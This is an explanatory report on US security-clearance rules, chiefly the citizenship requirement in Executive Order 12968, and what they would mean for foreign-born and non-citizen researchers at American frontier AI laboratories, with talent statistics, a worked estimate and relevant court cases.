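# Foreign-born AI researchers and eligibility for US security clearances

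## What a security clearance is and why AI laboratories raise the question

A security clearance is a finding by the US government that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Only US citizens can hold one. The companies that build the most capable AI models in the United States, usually called frontier laboratories, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They employ many researchers who grew up in other countries, some of whom have never become citizens. This hardly matters while the laboratories do ordinary commercial research. But if the government brings a laboratory into classified work, or decides that the laboratory's own work needs similar protection, some of the people who know the work best may have to stop doing it.

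### Classification levels

US officials classify information by the harm its release could do. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the federal rules for classified work in industry still cited in July 2026, sets three levels. Information is Confidential if one could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is "serious", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if in significant doubt.

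Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a category of information defined by its source, though people often mistake it for a fourth level above Top Secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* for industrial security describes it as classified intelligence that concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes, and that needs its own formal access system. A person therefore needs a separate approval for SCI on top of a clearance, and the agency that owns the information may add conditions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, gives two common examples in its *FAQS* on adjudication: some agencies require a polygraph, and some require that the person have no foreign-born relatives. The second condition would exclude nearly every immigrant, naturalized or not, from those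 agencies' most sensitive material.

The Department of Energy, which guards nuclear-weapon data, calls its clearances "L" and "Q" authorizations. These correspond to Secret and Top Secret eligibility.

### Eligibility and access

A clearance does not give its holder access to everything classified at that level. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which is still the basis for the personnel side of the system, sets three conditions an employee must meet before seeing classified information. The government must have investigated the employee and found them eligible, the employee must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they must need to know the particular information. Whoever already holds the information decides whether the employee needs to know it, and must also check that their eligibility is in order. So an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for a cyber-defence project is not entitled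 to see the Top Secret missile data that a colleague works with.

Eligibility for a clearance also depends on need. Under the same order, agencies may grant eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for contractors, forbids companies to use clearance requests to build a "cache of cleared employees". An AI laboratory therefore cannot get its staff cleared merely because it suspects the government will classify its research in two years. It must tie each request to a classified contract, or at least a bid for one.

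### How a person gets a clearance

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own; their employer has to start the process. The employer also needs its own clearance before its staff can see classified information.

A company, like a person, cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it for a particular piece of work that requires classified information. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and not be under so much foreign ownership or influence that clearing it would harm the national interest. Three of its people must hold clearances: the senior official with final authority over the site, the security officer, and the official responsible for insider threats. The rulebook expressly requires the last two to be US citizens, and the first must be one too because only citizens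 can hold clearances. A laboratory with a non-citizen in overall charge would therefore have to rearrange its management before it could take on classified work.

Once the company is eligible, it decides which jobs require access and puts forward the people who do them. Each person fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that asks for information including ten years of employment history and details of relatives. They also supply fingerprints and proof of citizenship, which for a naturalized citizen can be a naturalization certificate or a US passport. The company can also start the process for someone it has not yet hired if the candidate has accepted a written offer in writing and the job will begin within 45 days of the clearance.

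Government investigators then take over. DCSA conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. Confidential and Secret clearances share one tier of investigation, while Top Secret and SCI require a more demanding one. A former CIA official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that investigators may look into a person's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal record and drug use, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family. He also reports figures published in February 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Even the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret cases took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114.

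Government adjudicators decide whether to grant a clearance by weighing the file against a common set of thirteen guidelines, and the employer has no say in the decision. The 1995 order directs adjudicators to resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can appeal to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. During the investigation, the government may grant temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, but only to citizens.

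A clearance also tends to end with the job. According to DCSA's *FAQs* for company security officers, it generally lasts as long as the person stays with the cleared contractor and is likely to need access.

### Why most AI researchers do not need one

Most frontier AI research is unclassified, and most people who do it need no clearance today. This is because the 2009 order allows officials to classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A training method that a company develops with its own money, on its own computers, for its own products meets none of these conditions, however valuable it would be to a foreign government. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

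Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The regulations define Restricted Data, a special class of nuclear secrets, as "all data concerning" (among other things) the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, regardless of who produced it. A laboratory that tests whether its model could help someone build a bomb might therefore come close to classified information even without a government contract.

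Three developments would bring more researchers into the clearance system. The most familiar is a classified contract, meaning one that requires classified information to perform, even if the contract itself is public. Laboratories already sell to the military. OpenAI signed a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department in mid-2025 to develop "national security and defense systems", as Wilkins notes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. The president told national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to seek "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Only the employees who handle the classified part of a contract need clearances, and that could be a team of thirty.

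Classified evaluations could affect more employees than a side project for one customer, because they concern a company's main models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Companies that take part give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Employees don't need a clearance to hand over a model, but they would need one to read classified test questions or learn in detail why the model crossed a classified threshold. Results could be sensitive too, since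 officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. The White House had not published its framework by September 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many laboratory employees the process involves.

The largest change would come if the government classified or restricted frontier AI work itself. Classifying it would be hard under the current executive order, because the government would first have to own or control the work, perhaps by funding it or taking it over. Congress could presumably write a broader rule, as it did for nuclear data. Restricting the work is easier. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that for about two weeks in June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to cut off its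 own foreign staff. Nothing was classified and clearances played no part, but whether someone could do the work depended on their nationality.

Pressure for tighter control comes mostly from fear of espionage. Arnold (2025), who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the laboratories still operate like commercial technology companies when the country should treat them as strategic assets. Military-grade security would very likely include clearances. The argument gained an example in October 2026, when federal agents arrested a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, but he has not been convicted. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that, according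 to people familiar with the company, anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI had reportedly begun limiting who could see sensitive work in 2025.

The case explains why nationality comes up, but it is weak evidence for clearances in particular. The alleged target was executives' conversations, which a citizen could also have recorded, and letting too many employees read code is a security weakness whatever their nationality.

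### Citizens, dual citizens, residents and visa holders

For a security clearance, the distinction that matters is whether someone is currently a US citizen. Discussions of "foreign researchers" often confuse citizenship with birthplace and immigration status.

A foreign-born person who has naturalized, or become a citizen by legal process after birth, meets the citizenship requirement for a clearance. So does a dual citizen, who holds US citizenship together with another country's, although the second citizenship may come up in the investigation. Lawful permanent residents and visa holders do not meet the requirement. A permanent resident has a green card and may live and work in the United States indefinitely, but remains a citizen of another country. A visa holder may stay for a limited time and purpose. Many researchers come on the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability in their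 field. A green card changes its holder's position under export-control law but not his or her eligibility for a clearance. The most that either kind of non-citizen can get is a Limited Access Authorization, a rare permission to see specified classified information for one project.

The official terms are confusing. Under the industrial-security definitions, a permanent resident is a "foreign national", meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States, but can also be a "U.S. person", a term that includes permanent residents. Someone born in American Samoa is usually a US national but not a citizen, and so is not a foreign national but is still ineligible under a rule that requires citizenship.

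### Four invented researchers

Suppose four people work on the same team at a frontier laboratory, and the government asks the team to do a classified evaluation of the laboratory's newest model. The four are invented and are not evidence, but they illustrate how differently the rules treat people.

- The first was born in Wuhan, moved to the United States to study and became a US citizen. Her parents still live in China. She meets the citizenship rule, so her case tests how adjudicators judge close family in a rival state, and how much naturalization is worth to someone who has it.
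- The second is a Canadian with a green card who has lived in the United States for ten years. He comes from a close ally, and investigators could check his last decade without leaving the country. His case tests the citizenship rule where its security rationale looks thinnest, and it raises the question of whether faster naturalization would solve the problem.
- The third is a Chinese citizen who has spent seven years in the United States on O-1 visas. Any policy of excluding non-citizens would fall on her early and hard. Her case tests what she could still do without a clearance, whether a limited authorization could ever cover her, and what the laboratory would lose if she had to leave the project.
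- The fourth is an American by birth who has lived in Zurich and London for the past nine years and has only just come home. He meets the citizenship rule without trying, but the people who can vouch for his adult life are mostly in Europe. DCSA lists extensive overseas activity among the most common causes of delay. His case tests how much foreign residence counts against a citizen, and whether US investigators know more about him than they could find out about the Canadian at the next desk.

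## How many frontier-laboratory researchers are foreign-born, and how many are citizens

Probably around two-thirds of the researchers at American frontier laboratories were born abroad. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them are now US citizens. No laboratory appears to publish a count, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirmed in July 2026 that "company-level figures are not public". The available statistics describe other groups, such as conference authors, senior professors and startup founders. Nearly all of them measure where people were born or went to university, but eligibility for a clearance doesn't depend on either.

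### Four measures that reports mix up

Reports on AI talent use four measures more or less interchangeably. A researcher can be foreign-born, foreign-educated (usually meaning their first university degree is from another country), a non-citizen, or a citizen of a country the US government treats as an adversary. In this debate the adversary is nearly always China. Of these, only non-citizenship rules out a clearance, although adversary citizenship matters a good deal under other rules, such as export controls.

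The four invented researchers show how much these measures can differ. Three are foreign-born. Two, the Canadian and the Chinese woman on the O-1 visa, are not US citizens, and only the Chinese woman is a citizen of an adversary. The American who lived in Zurich and London fits none of these categories, but many studies would count him as foreign-educated if he took a degree there. In that case, a survey could accurately count 100 percent of the team as "foreign-born or foreign-educated", although half of them meet the citizenship rule.

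Journalists sometimes guess a person's citizenship from their background. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the Financial Express article *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* listed executives who might lose access. It referred to one man's "Indian passport" but gave no evidence of his citizenship beyond his career and origins, and an Indian-born executive may well have been a US citizen for years.

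### CSET's 70 percent

The most quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers 217 researchers at US institutions who ranked in the top 100 on at least one of three measures: AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, citations, and h-index, a score that rises with the number of well-cited papers. CSET analysts searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for signs that a person had been born, attended high school or studied for a degree outside the United States, and found them for 152 of the 217, or 70 percent. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with 9.

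This is good evidence that American AI research has relied heavily on immigrants, but much weaker evidence about the staff of a frontier laboratory in 2026. About 74 percent of the 217 worked mainly at universities during the period, and most were late in their careers or had retired. The list of most-cited researchers somewhat reduces the concern about university researchers, because 61 of its 100 members worked in industry and its foreign share, 69 percent, was close to that of the most-published list. But the papers all date from before the release of ChatGPT, and the laboratories have hired many people since.

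The figure is an even weaker guide to citizenship. CSET had no systematic data on citizenship or visas and makes no claims about immigration status. It judges that most of the foreign researchers probably arrived before 2010. Someone who came to the United States in 2005 and became a professor has had plenty of time to naturalize, so the non-citizen share of this group could be far below 70 percent. The classification also counts Americans who went abroad for a doctorate as foreign and misses immigrants whose backgrounds the analysts could not establish.

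### Conference authors by first degree

MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, studied a younger and more active group by sampling authors at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective venues in the field. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference, with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The sample includes academics and graduate students as well as company researchers. MacroPolo assigned each author to the country where they earned their first degree.

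By that measure, China produced 47 percent of the authors worldwide in 2022, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The worldwide share is a poor guide to the share at American laboratories, since many of those authors work in China. Among authors at US institutions, 38 percent had first degrees from China and 37 percent had first degrees from the US, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

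Since 37 percent of the researchers in the sample had American first degrees, about 63 percent had earned theirs elsewhere, compared with 69 percent in 2019. This 6-point difference does not establish a decline, because the margin of error is 7 points for the whole sample and wider for any part of it. The one-point lead of Chinese graduates over American ones is also too small to be meaningful.

The country where a researcher earned a first degree is a crude proxy for origin and a worse one for nationality. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core technology team for the video model Sora, who finished high school in Nanjing and took his first degree at Berkeley. MacroPolo's method would classify him as American. Someone who took a first degree in China and became a US citizen fifteen years ago would be classified as Chinese. MacroPolo also mistakenly described 42 percent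 of top researchers as "foreign nationals" working in another country, although its staff had collected data on degrees and employers, not nationality.

The same research program supplied the best evidence on whether Chinese researchers stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. All 100 had first degrees from China and worked or studied at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. Those still at US institutions included 41 who worked for companies, 40 professors and 6 doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company group worked for seven large technology firms, including Google and Meta.

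Sheehan and Zhuang did not ask about citizenship, but their result is relevant because people who stay have time to naturalize. Everyone in this group had been in the country for at least six years, apart from any time abroad. Some have presumably become citizens, while others are still waiting for green cards. A snapshot of where people studied can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

### A later count that should not be relied on

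Some articles cite newer figures under MacroPolo's name. According to a page of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* headed "Version 3.0", 38 percent of top conference authors in 2024 were educated in China, and 72 percent of China-educated researchers now work in the United States. The Just Security article repeated both figures in July 2026.

There are strong reasons to doubt the Version 3.0 figures. MacroPolo has shut down, and the closing notice above its *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* states that "no new work will be published" on the site. The Version 3.0 page names no authors, and its figures conflict with the tracker it supposedly updates. It gives 16 percent as the share of China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang report 37 percent from the original data. It also presents 38 percent as a rise from 29 percent,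 without mentioning the 47 percent that MacroPolo found in 2022.

Other pages on the archived site have similar problems. The site credits *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* to Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot (2020) and dates it June 2020, but the text cites a 2024 conference. The text also puts the foreign-born share of AI researchers at top US institutions above 65 percent, which is plausible but not reliable enough to cite as a measurement. Somebody seems to have rewritten parts of the archive after MacroPolo closed. The 2022 results remain the latest from this series with a known author and method.

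### Founders and famous hires

Studies of company founders often appear in the same arguments. CSET researchers reported in Morning Consult's *Immigration and the Future of U.S. AI* that 34 of the 50 companies (68 percent) on a Forbes list of promising American AI firms had at least one immigrant founder. Only 44 percent of the individual founders were immigrants. A 2020 CSET study found nearly the same shares, 66 and 42 percent.

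The percentage for companies is higher because a company counts if at least one of its founders is an immigrant. Suppose every company had two founders, and each founder had a 44 percent chance of being an immigrant. The chance that neither was an immigrant would be 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31 percent, so about 69 percent of companies would have at least one immigrant founder. Summaries tend to omit this distinction. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) opens with the claim that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI startups, although its main text gives the correct version.

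Later editions of the Forbes list produced similar results. *AI and Immigrants* (2023), from the National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), found that 28 of the 43 US companies on that year's list had an immigrant founder. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) puts the share at 60 percent for the US companies on a more recent list. These figures are weak evidence of who works at a frontier laboratory, because they cover only founders and Forbes chose the companies for their business applications.

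When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reported that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. Kraus reports that six of the eight people who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States, and that most of OpenAI's nine original researchers appear to have been immigrants.

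These lists show that immigrants have been central to the most important work, which matters if a project depends on a few particular people. But they cannot be used to estimate the foreign-born share of a whole laboratory's researchers. Meta was recruiting star researchers, so its 11 hires are not a random sample of its research staff. The reports also do not give the number of US citizens among the 11.

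### What the public data show about citizenship

Universities do track citizenship, so the figures for new doctorates are more useful here. According to the Institute for Progress, foreign nationals earned more than half of the science and engineering doctorates from US universities from 2015 through 2017. Kraus reports that non-citizens earn the majority of US doctorates in AI-related fields. Laboratories recruit heavily from these programs, so they probably employ many non-citizens.

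These figures describe people at graduation, and a student who finished in 2016 could be a citizen by now. CSET reports that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates from top American AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once eligible. That figure combines the two, however, and permanent residency alone does not qualify anyone for a clearance.

Visa records cover only part of the non-citizen workforce. The best-documented visa is the H-1B, which lets companies employ foreign professionals for several years. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that H-1B holders make up 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce. This figure leaves out everyone with a green card or an O-1 visa, which helps explain why it seems low beside the other figures. It is also uncertain because it depends on the total number of AI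 jobs, estimates of which range from about 50,000 to 200,000.

Filings by individual companies are more current. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 in the same quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. Both companies are evidently hiring, or trying to hire, more people from abroad. The filings do not show how many non-citizens already work there, or how many of the new hires do research.

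The laboratories could presumably produce the number, since Anthropic could hardly have cut off its foreign staff in June 2026 without a list of them. But that list would undercount the people ineligible for clearances, because it would omit permanent residents, such as the hypothetical Canadian, whom export-control law does not treat as foreign persons.

There is even less evidence about citizens of adversary countries. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that argues for much tighter security, says that "a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals", but gives no number. This may be true. MacroPolo's results support the related claim that a large fraction of top researchers at US institutions took their first degrees in China, but some of those people are now US citizens, and no public dataset separates them from the rest.

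### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

To see why the missing number matters, suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, a total chosen for easy arithmetic. Real totals depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) gives six estimates for OpenAI, ranging from 175 to 845, and then settles on a much stricter count of 96.

Suppose also that 65 percent of the 1,000 are foreign-born. This is an assumption too, though it sits close to the figures for neighbouring groups: MacroPolo's 63 percent with foreign first degrees, CSET's 70 percent, and the 65 percent of Silicon Valley computing and mathematics professionals who were born abroad, according to Morning Consult. The other 350 researchers are citizens by birth. If *f* is the foreign-born share and *n* is the share of foreign-born researchers who have naturalized, then

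number who cannot be cleared = 1,000 × *f* × (1 − *n*)

There is no good evidence on the value of *n* at any laboratory, so the table below uses 30, 50 and 70 percent. It also varies the foreign-born share for comparison.

| Foreign-born share | 30% naturalized | 50% naturalized | 70% naturalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 250 | 150 |
| 65% | 455 | 325 | 195 |
| 80% | 560 | 400 | 240 |

With the foreign-born share fixed at 65 percent, the number of researchers who could not be cleared ranges from 195 to 455, or from about a fifth to nearly half of the laboratory's researchers. Statistics on birthplace and education would be the same at both ends of that range.

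The formula multiplies the foreign-born share by the fraction of foreign-born researchers who have not naturalized, so halving either one halves the result. A laboratory with more immigrants can therefore have fewer researchers who are ineligible. If 80 percent of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers are foreign-born and 70 percent of those have naturalized, 240 are ineligible. At a laboratory of the same size where 50 percent are foreign-born and 30 percent of those have naturalized, 350 are ineligible.

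The naturalization rate is a bigger source of uncertainty than the foreign-born share. The available studies suggest that 60 to 70 percent of researchers are foreign-born. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimated number of citizens by only 50 if half of the foreign-born researchers have naturalized. If 65 percent are foreign-born, moving the naturalization rate from 30 to 70 percent changes the estimate by 260. The rate probably also varies within a laboratory, because researchers who arrived long ago have had more time to naturalize than recent graduates, and long green-card queues delay people from India and China in particular.

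All of these numbers are minimums because they include only people whom the citizenship rule excludes. Some citizens will also fail the investigation or decline to go through it.

The exclusions hurt the laboratory more when the classified project is larger. In the middle case, the laboratory can choose a classified team of thirty from 675 citizens. It can probably fill the team unless the work needs a specialist who is one of the 325 non-citizens. If the government classified the laboratory's main research, all 325 would have to stop working on it.

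## The rule that only US citizens may be cleared

The rule limiting security clearances to US citizens comes from a clause in an executive order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1995. No general act of Congress imposes this limit, and any later president could rewrite the clause. In the middle case of the 1,000-researcher laboratory, the clause makes 325 people ineligible. If a president changed it, separate rules for intelligence and nuclear secrets would still block some access.

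### The executive order

Section 3.1(b) of Executive Order 12968, published in the Federal Register in August 1995, provides that eligibility "shall be granted only to employees who are United States citizens". The same sentence also requires a completed investigation and a personal history that shows loyalty, honesty and "freedom from conflicting allegiances", among other qualities.

The order defines "employee" broadly enough to cover staff at AI laboratories. Besides civil servants and soldiers, the term includes consultants, grantees and the staff of contractors and subcontractors. A researcher paid entirely by OpenAI would count as an employee under the order once she worked on a classified contract. The president and vice president are the only officeholders the definition excludes.

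The citizenship clause has two exceptions. Section 2.6 lets agencies give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to particular information, and is the basis for the Limited Access Authorization. Section 3.3 covers temporary eligibility during an investigation and preserves any statutory power an agency head has to waive the usual requirements. Neither is a normal route to a clearance for a permanent resident.

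President George W. Bush amended the order in 2008 to add continuous checks on people who already hold clearances, but he kept the citizenship clause. There is no sign that anyone has changed it since January 2025. In July 2026, the contractor rulebook still cited the order as part of its legal authority.

### What Congress required

Clinton's order followed a law that Congress passed in 1994 after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow. The law (50 U.S.C. 3161) gave the president 180 days to set procedures for access to classified information across the executive branch. Clinton signed the order on 2 August 1995, nearly four months late.

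The law sets some minimum requirements for those procedures but does not mention citizenship. Before giving someone access, agencies must investigate them and find that access is clearly consistent with national security. People with access must let investigators see their financial and travel records. If agencies deny or revoke someone's access, they must normally explain why and give that person a chance to respond.

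Congress has amended the section twice. In 1999 it allowed investigators to examine computers used for government work, and in 2002 it updated a reference to congressional committees.

Congress left the decision on citizenship to the president, though it has disqualified other groups by statute. The Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, forbids agencies from clearing anyone who unlawfully uses controlled drugs. It also generally bars people who have spent at least a year in prison for a crime from access to the most sensitive information.

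### The rules for contractors

A frontier laboratory would encounter the citizenship rule through the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR part 117). Section 117.10, on employees' eligibility, relies on the executive order's limit of clearances to citizens without stating it outright, and adds practical details. For example, applicants who claim US citizenship must show the company original documents or certified copies.

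The company must also "make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require access to classified information. This obligation starts well before anyone applies for a clearance. If a laboratory were planning a classified evaluation, its managers would have to consider whether the Canadian's job might expose him to classified material and, if so, change his duties or keep that part of the work away from him.

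The Defense Department issued the manual in its current form in December 2020. The July 2026 edition records no amendment to section 117.10.

The manual allows agencies to give individuals access directly, outside the contractor program, for instance by hiring a laboratory researcher as a consultant. The citizenship rule still applies, because agencies must follow Executive Order 12968, which covers consultants.

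### Intelligence sources and methods

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) has its own citizenship rule. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, controls access to SCI. An order on classified work in industry, reprinted in the U.S. Code, expressly reserves that authority to the director. The director's rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 704, which the director's office (ODNI, 2008) put into effect on 1 October 2008.

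Directive 704 requires US citizenship but allows exceptions. Only the director or a designee can exempt a non-citizen, and the request must include a letter that shows a compelling need on specific national security grounds. The contractor manual excludes intelligence information from Limited Access Authorizations, so an exemption is probably the only way the Canadian could see SCI. In practice, an intelligence agency would have to argue his case to the director.

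Non-citizen relatives can be an obstacle even for citizens. Under ODNI's *ICD 704*, people with non-citizens in their immediate family may get access through a condition, a deviation or a waiver. A condition adds extra safeguards to the person's access. With a deviation, the agency accepts a significant gap in the investigation, and with a waiver it accepts a serious concern that would normally rule the person out. The head of an intelligence agency can approve any of these after finding that the risk is manageable.

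The researcher from Wuhan therefore meets the citizenship requirement for SCI, but she would probably still need an exception if her parents are Chinese citizens. Some agencies are stricter and, according to DCSA, accept nobody with foreign-born relatives.

### Nuclear secrets

Clinton's order also covers nuclear secrets, because its definition of classified information includes whatever the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects. The citizenship rule therefore applies to the Energy Department's L and Q authorizations.

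A statute also governs access to Restricted Data. Before granting access, Section 145 of the Act requires the government to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and to find that the access will not endanger "the common defense and security". The section does not require citizenship. This was probably not an oversight, because Congress did mention non-citizens elsewhere in the Act, which originally barred any "alien" from holding a licence for a commercial reactor.

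A non-citizen at an AI laboratory cannot get any access to Restricted Data, because a Limited Access Authorization cannot cover it. Some foreign nationals do see American nuclear secrets, but only through their own governments. The Act lets the United States share nuclear information with allies under formal agreements. The United States has had such an agreement with the United Kingdom since 1958, so a weapons scientist in Britain may receive data that a British researcher in San Francisco could not.

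### What the courts have decided

The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled directly on the citizenship requirement for clearances, but two of its decisions show how a challenge would probably go.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance, or only whether the Navy had followed the proper steps.

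The Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not examine the reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority over classified information comes primarily from the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief, and does not depend on Congress granting it. He also wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that people with the necessary expertise should judge whether someone will betray secrets.

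*Egan* has limits. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress could provide for more review. The case also concerned a judgment about one man after an investigation, whereas the citizenship rule excludes millions of people without investigating them. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to pursue constitutional claims even though the law gave the agency's director very wide discretion to fire people. A non-citizen could therefore probably get a court to hear a constitutional challenge, but winning would be much harder.

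The Supreme Court has come closest to the citizenship question in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976). For decades the Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, had barred non-citizens from most federal jobs. Five permanent residents from China, including one who had applied to be a janitor, sued after losing out on such jobs in San Francisco.

The government defended the ban partly by arguing that it gave immigrants a reason to naturalize and gave the president something to offer in negotiations with other countries. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that these reasons might support a ban imposed by Congress or the president, but the Commission could not rely on them because it had no responsibility for immigration or foreign policy. Its job was to run an efficient civil service, and there was no evidence that it had weighed the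 convenience of a blanket ban against the talent the government would lose.

President Gerald Ford restored the ban three months later through Executive Order 11935, which limits the competitive civil service to citizens and nationals, with exceptions where a job cannot otherwise be filled efficiently. The plaintiffs sued again and lost because this time the president had made the decision. The ban is still in force and covers most civil-service jobs, but not jobs at private companies. It would prevent a government AI institute from hiring the Canadian through ordinary hiring, but would not affect his laboratory job.

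*Hampton* is therefore little help in overturning the clearance rule. A president imposed that rule to protect secrets, which is plainly a presidential responsibility. Stevens also accepted that citizenship is a legitimate requirement for some sensitive positions. The decision would be more useful against an agency that had no security role and, on its own authority, barred non-citizens from unclassified AI work.

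### Who could change the rule

Because the citizenship clause is in an executive order, a president could remove it or add exceptions without asking Congress. The table shows where the main requirements come from.

| Requirement | Source | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Only citizens can hold a clearance | Executive Order 12968 | The president |
| Contractors must keep non-citizens out of duties that may need access | 32 CFR 117.10 | The Defense Department, in agreement with other agencies |
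| Only citizens can see SCI, with rare exceptions | Directive 704 | The Director of National Intelligence |
| Investigation and a security finding before access | 50 U.S.C. 3161 | Congress, though the president can permit exceptions |
| Investigation and a security finding before access to Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | Congress |
| Only citizens and nationals can hold most civil-service jobs | Executive Order 11935 | The president |

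Presidents have changed this system on their own before. In January 2017, three days before he left office, Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13764. The order replaced individual phrases in the civil-service regulations, according to the text published by JURIST, a legal news service. It also revoked a 1953 order by President Dwight Eisenhower that had governed security checks on federal employees for more than sixty years. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* still referred to Eisenhower's order until a revision took effect in January 2018.

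In January 2025, President Donald Trump gave a group of White House appointees interim clearances for Top Secret information and sensitive compartmented information (SCI). They had immediate access to classified facilities and technology, according to ClearanceJobs' *Trump Signs Two Security Clearance Related Executive Orders* (2025). The clearances were to last up to six months while the appointees were investigated. Homeland Security News Wire repeats a report that one White House aide, Natalie Harp, put off the usual vetting for over a year while working, although she has since received a clearance.

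The memorandum did not concern citizenship, but it set aside, at least temporarily, the background investigation that Congress had required by law. The law allows this because it requires the investigation "except as may be permitted by the President". A president who can postpone a statutory requirement should find it easier to amend a citizenship rule that appears only in an executive order.

If a president wanted to make permanent residents from close allies eligible, amending section 3.1(b) would be the easiest step. The Defense Department would also have to revise the contractor manual, whose guidance would otherwise still be to keep the Canadian away from classified duties. The Director of National Intelligence would have to decide whether to change Directive 704, though the president could order the change. For nuclear information, the Canadian would still need the investigation and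 security finding that the Atomic Energy Act requires. Foreign governments often share secrets with the United States on the condition that it will not pass them to citizens of third countries, and a clearance would not entitle the Canadian to see those.

Congress could prevent all of this by writing the citizenship requirement into law, as it did with the bar on clearing unlawful drug users. It is less clear whether Congress could force an unwilling president to clear non-citizens. *Egan* bases the president's authority over clearances on the Constitution, and a president would very likely argue that such a law interfered with that authority.

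### Citizenship and national origin

Section 3.1(c) of Clinton's order states that the government "does not discriminate on the basis of" national origin, among other characteristics, when it grants access to classified information. An adjacent clause excludes every non-citizen, but the two are consistent because national origin refers to where a person or their ancestors came from, while citizenship is a legal status that a person can acquire.

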